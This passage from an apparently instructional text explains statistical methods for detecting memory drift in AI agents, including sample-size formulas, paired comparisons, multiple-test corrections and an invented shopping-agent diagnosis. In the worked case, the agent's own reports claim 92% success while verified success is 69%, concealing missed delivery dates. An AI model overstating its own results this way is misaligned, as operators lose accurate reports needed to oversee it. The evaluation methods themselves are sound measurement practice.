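Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and δ is the difference between them. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level), and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if there is one (the power). When both rates are near 50%, the part in square brackets is about 0.5, and the formula becomes n = 3.92/δ².

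The number falls if the agent attempts the same tasks with both stores. Some tasks are harder than others, so two separate sets may differ in difficulty by chance, and pairing removes this source of error. If d is the fraction of tasks on which exactly one of the stores leads to success, then:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

| Difference to detect | Separate tasks, per store | Same tasks with both stores, if d = 20% |
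|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 620 |
| 10 points | 390 | 150 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general version of this formula and recommends pairing wherever possible. (His example says that pairing cuts the variance by a third when two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but the assumptions he states give a cut of one half.)

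By the formula for separate tasks, Hu and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more with their 100 test tasks. Their results are more precise than that because they used the same tasks for each condition and averaged two runs, but differences of a few points could still be due to chance.

Repeating a task doesn't make it a new task. If an agent attempts 100 tasks ten times each, the operator has 1,000 results but still knows about only 100 tasks. Miller separates the variance of an average score into two parts:

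variance = (variation between tasks + luck within a task / K) / n

Increasing K, the number of attempts at each of n tasks, reduces the variance due to luck but not the variance between tasks. In Miller's example, where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second attempt at every task cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Unlimited attempts at 100 such tasks would be about as informative as one attempt at each of 300 different tasks.

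Closely related tasks cause a similar problem. An operator learns little more from ten orders that differ only in the customer's name than from one order. When Miller accounted for related questions in two existing tests, the standard error was up to three times larger than the usual calculation gave.

Early luck can shape everything an agent later saves to a growing memory store, so results from one store, even over thousands of tasks, may not be typical of the memory system. A researcher judging the system's design therefore needs several runs that each start from the beginning, although an operator judging one deployed agent can test just that agent's store.

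Running many tests also creates false alarms. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one finds a difference by luck is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, and one loss is enough for a verdict of drift. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, the next smallest below 0.05/6, and so on. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

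Kaplan recommends two further checks that would suit memory stores. The first is to compare a system with itself, which here would mean running the same store twice. The difference between the runs should be close to zero, and the fraction of tasks whose result changes shows how much of d is due to chance. The second is to introduce a known amount of the problem. An operator could add 20 logs that skip the delivery date to a copy of the store. If the tests don't detect them, a clean result for the real store is only weak evidence that it is free of the problem.

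### A worked diagnosis

In an invented case, a shopping agent started with 100 demonstrations and has since added 900 of its own records, which now make up 90% of its memory (the availability share). Over six months, their share of the records it uses (the use share) has risen from 30% to 88%. The agent's success test checks the item and the price but not the delivery date. The rule about delivery dates appears only in a staff manual and the demonstrations.

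The operator tests the agent on the same orders with three memory stores. The first holds the original 100 demonstrations, the second adds the agent's 900 records, and the third replaces those records with matched human-written ones.

| Measure | Original store | Full store | Store with human-written replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success, 1,000 new orders | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Success by the agent's own report, same orders | 74% | 92% | 83% |
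| Verified success after a change to the site, 1,000 orders | 52% | 53% | 54% |
| Delivery date met, 400 orders that gave one | 93% | 74% | 92% |
| Effective number of working methods | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Verified success with a new model, 1,000 orders | 66% | 73% | 73% |

The agent's own records clearly raise verified success. With the full store, the agent succeeded on 140 orders where it had failed with the original store, and failed on 60 where it had succeeded. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test for results of this kind. The test measures how likely such a split would be if both stores were equally good, and a split of 140 to 60 would be very unlikely. The gain is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 10.7.

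Most of this gain remains after a change of model, so it doesn't depend much on the tendencies of the model that wrote the records. The human-written replacements do about as well, which suggests that the agent benefits from having 900 more examples rather than from having written them. The range of methods has barely changed, and the agent does no worse on the altered site than before.

This is drift, even though verified success has risen, because the agent's own records cause it to miss more delivery dates. The share of dates it meets is 19 percentage points lower with the full store, and replacing its records with human-written ones reverses nearly all of that loss. The agent's reports would have hidden the problem, since it claims success on 92% of the orders.

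Deleting the 900 records would fix the dates but lose the 8-point gain. The operator could instead correct the logs that skip the date, add the date to the success test and run the comparison again. If the agent then met about 93% of the dates and still completed 69% of the orders, the same rise in the use share would count as useful adaptation.

Suppose another agent completes 63% of 1,000 orders with its full store and 61% with its original one. With the full store, it meets 92% of delivery dates instead of 93%, and its effective number of methods is 3.0 instead of 3.1. If the two stores give different results on 20% of the orders, the confidence interval for the gain in completion rate runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points. The added records may have had no effect, or they may have raised the completion rate by more than 4 points.

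The lack of a significant gain in the test does not show that this is drift. Kaplan's approach is to state how large a change the test could have missed, which here is almost 5 points. Before testing, the operator should decide on the smallest gain that would matter. If that is 2 points, an interval entirely below 2 would rule out a worthwhile gain, and an interval entirely above zero would confirm some gain. This interval does neither, so the question remains open. If the true gain is 2 points, the operator would need about 3,900 orders for an 80% chance of detecting it, and even more to rule out a small loss in the delivery dates.
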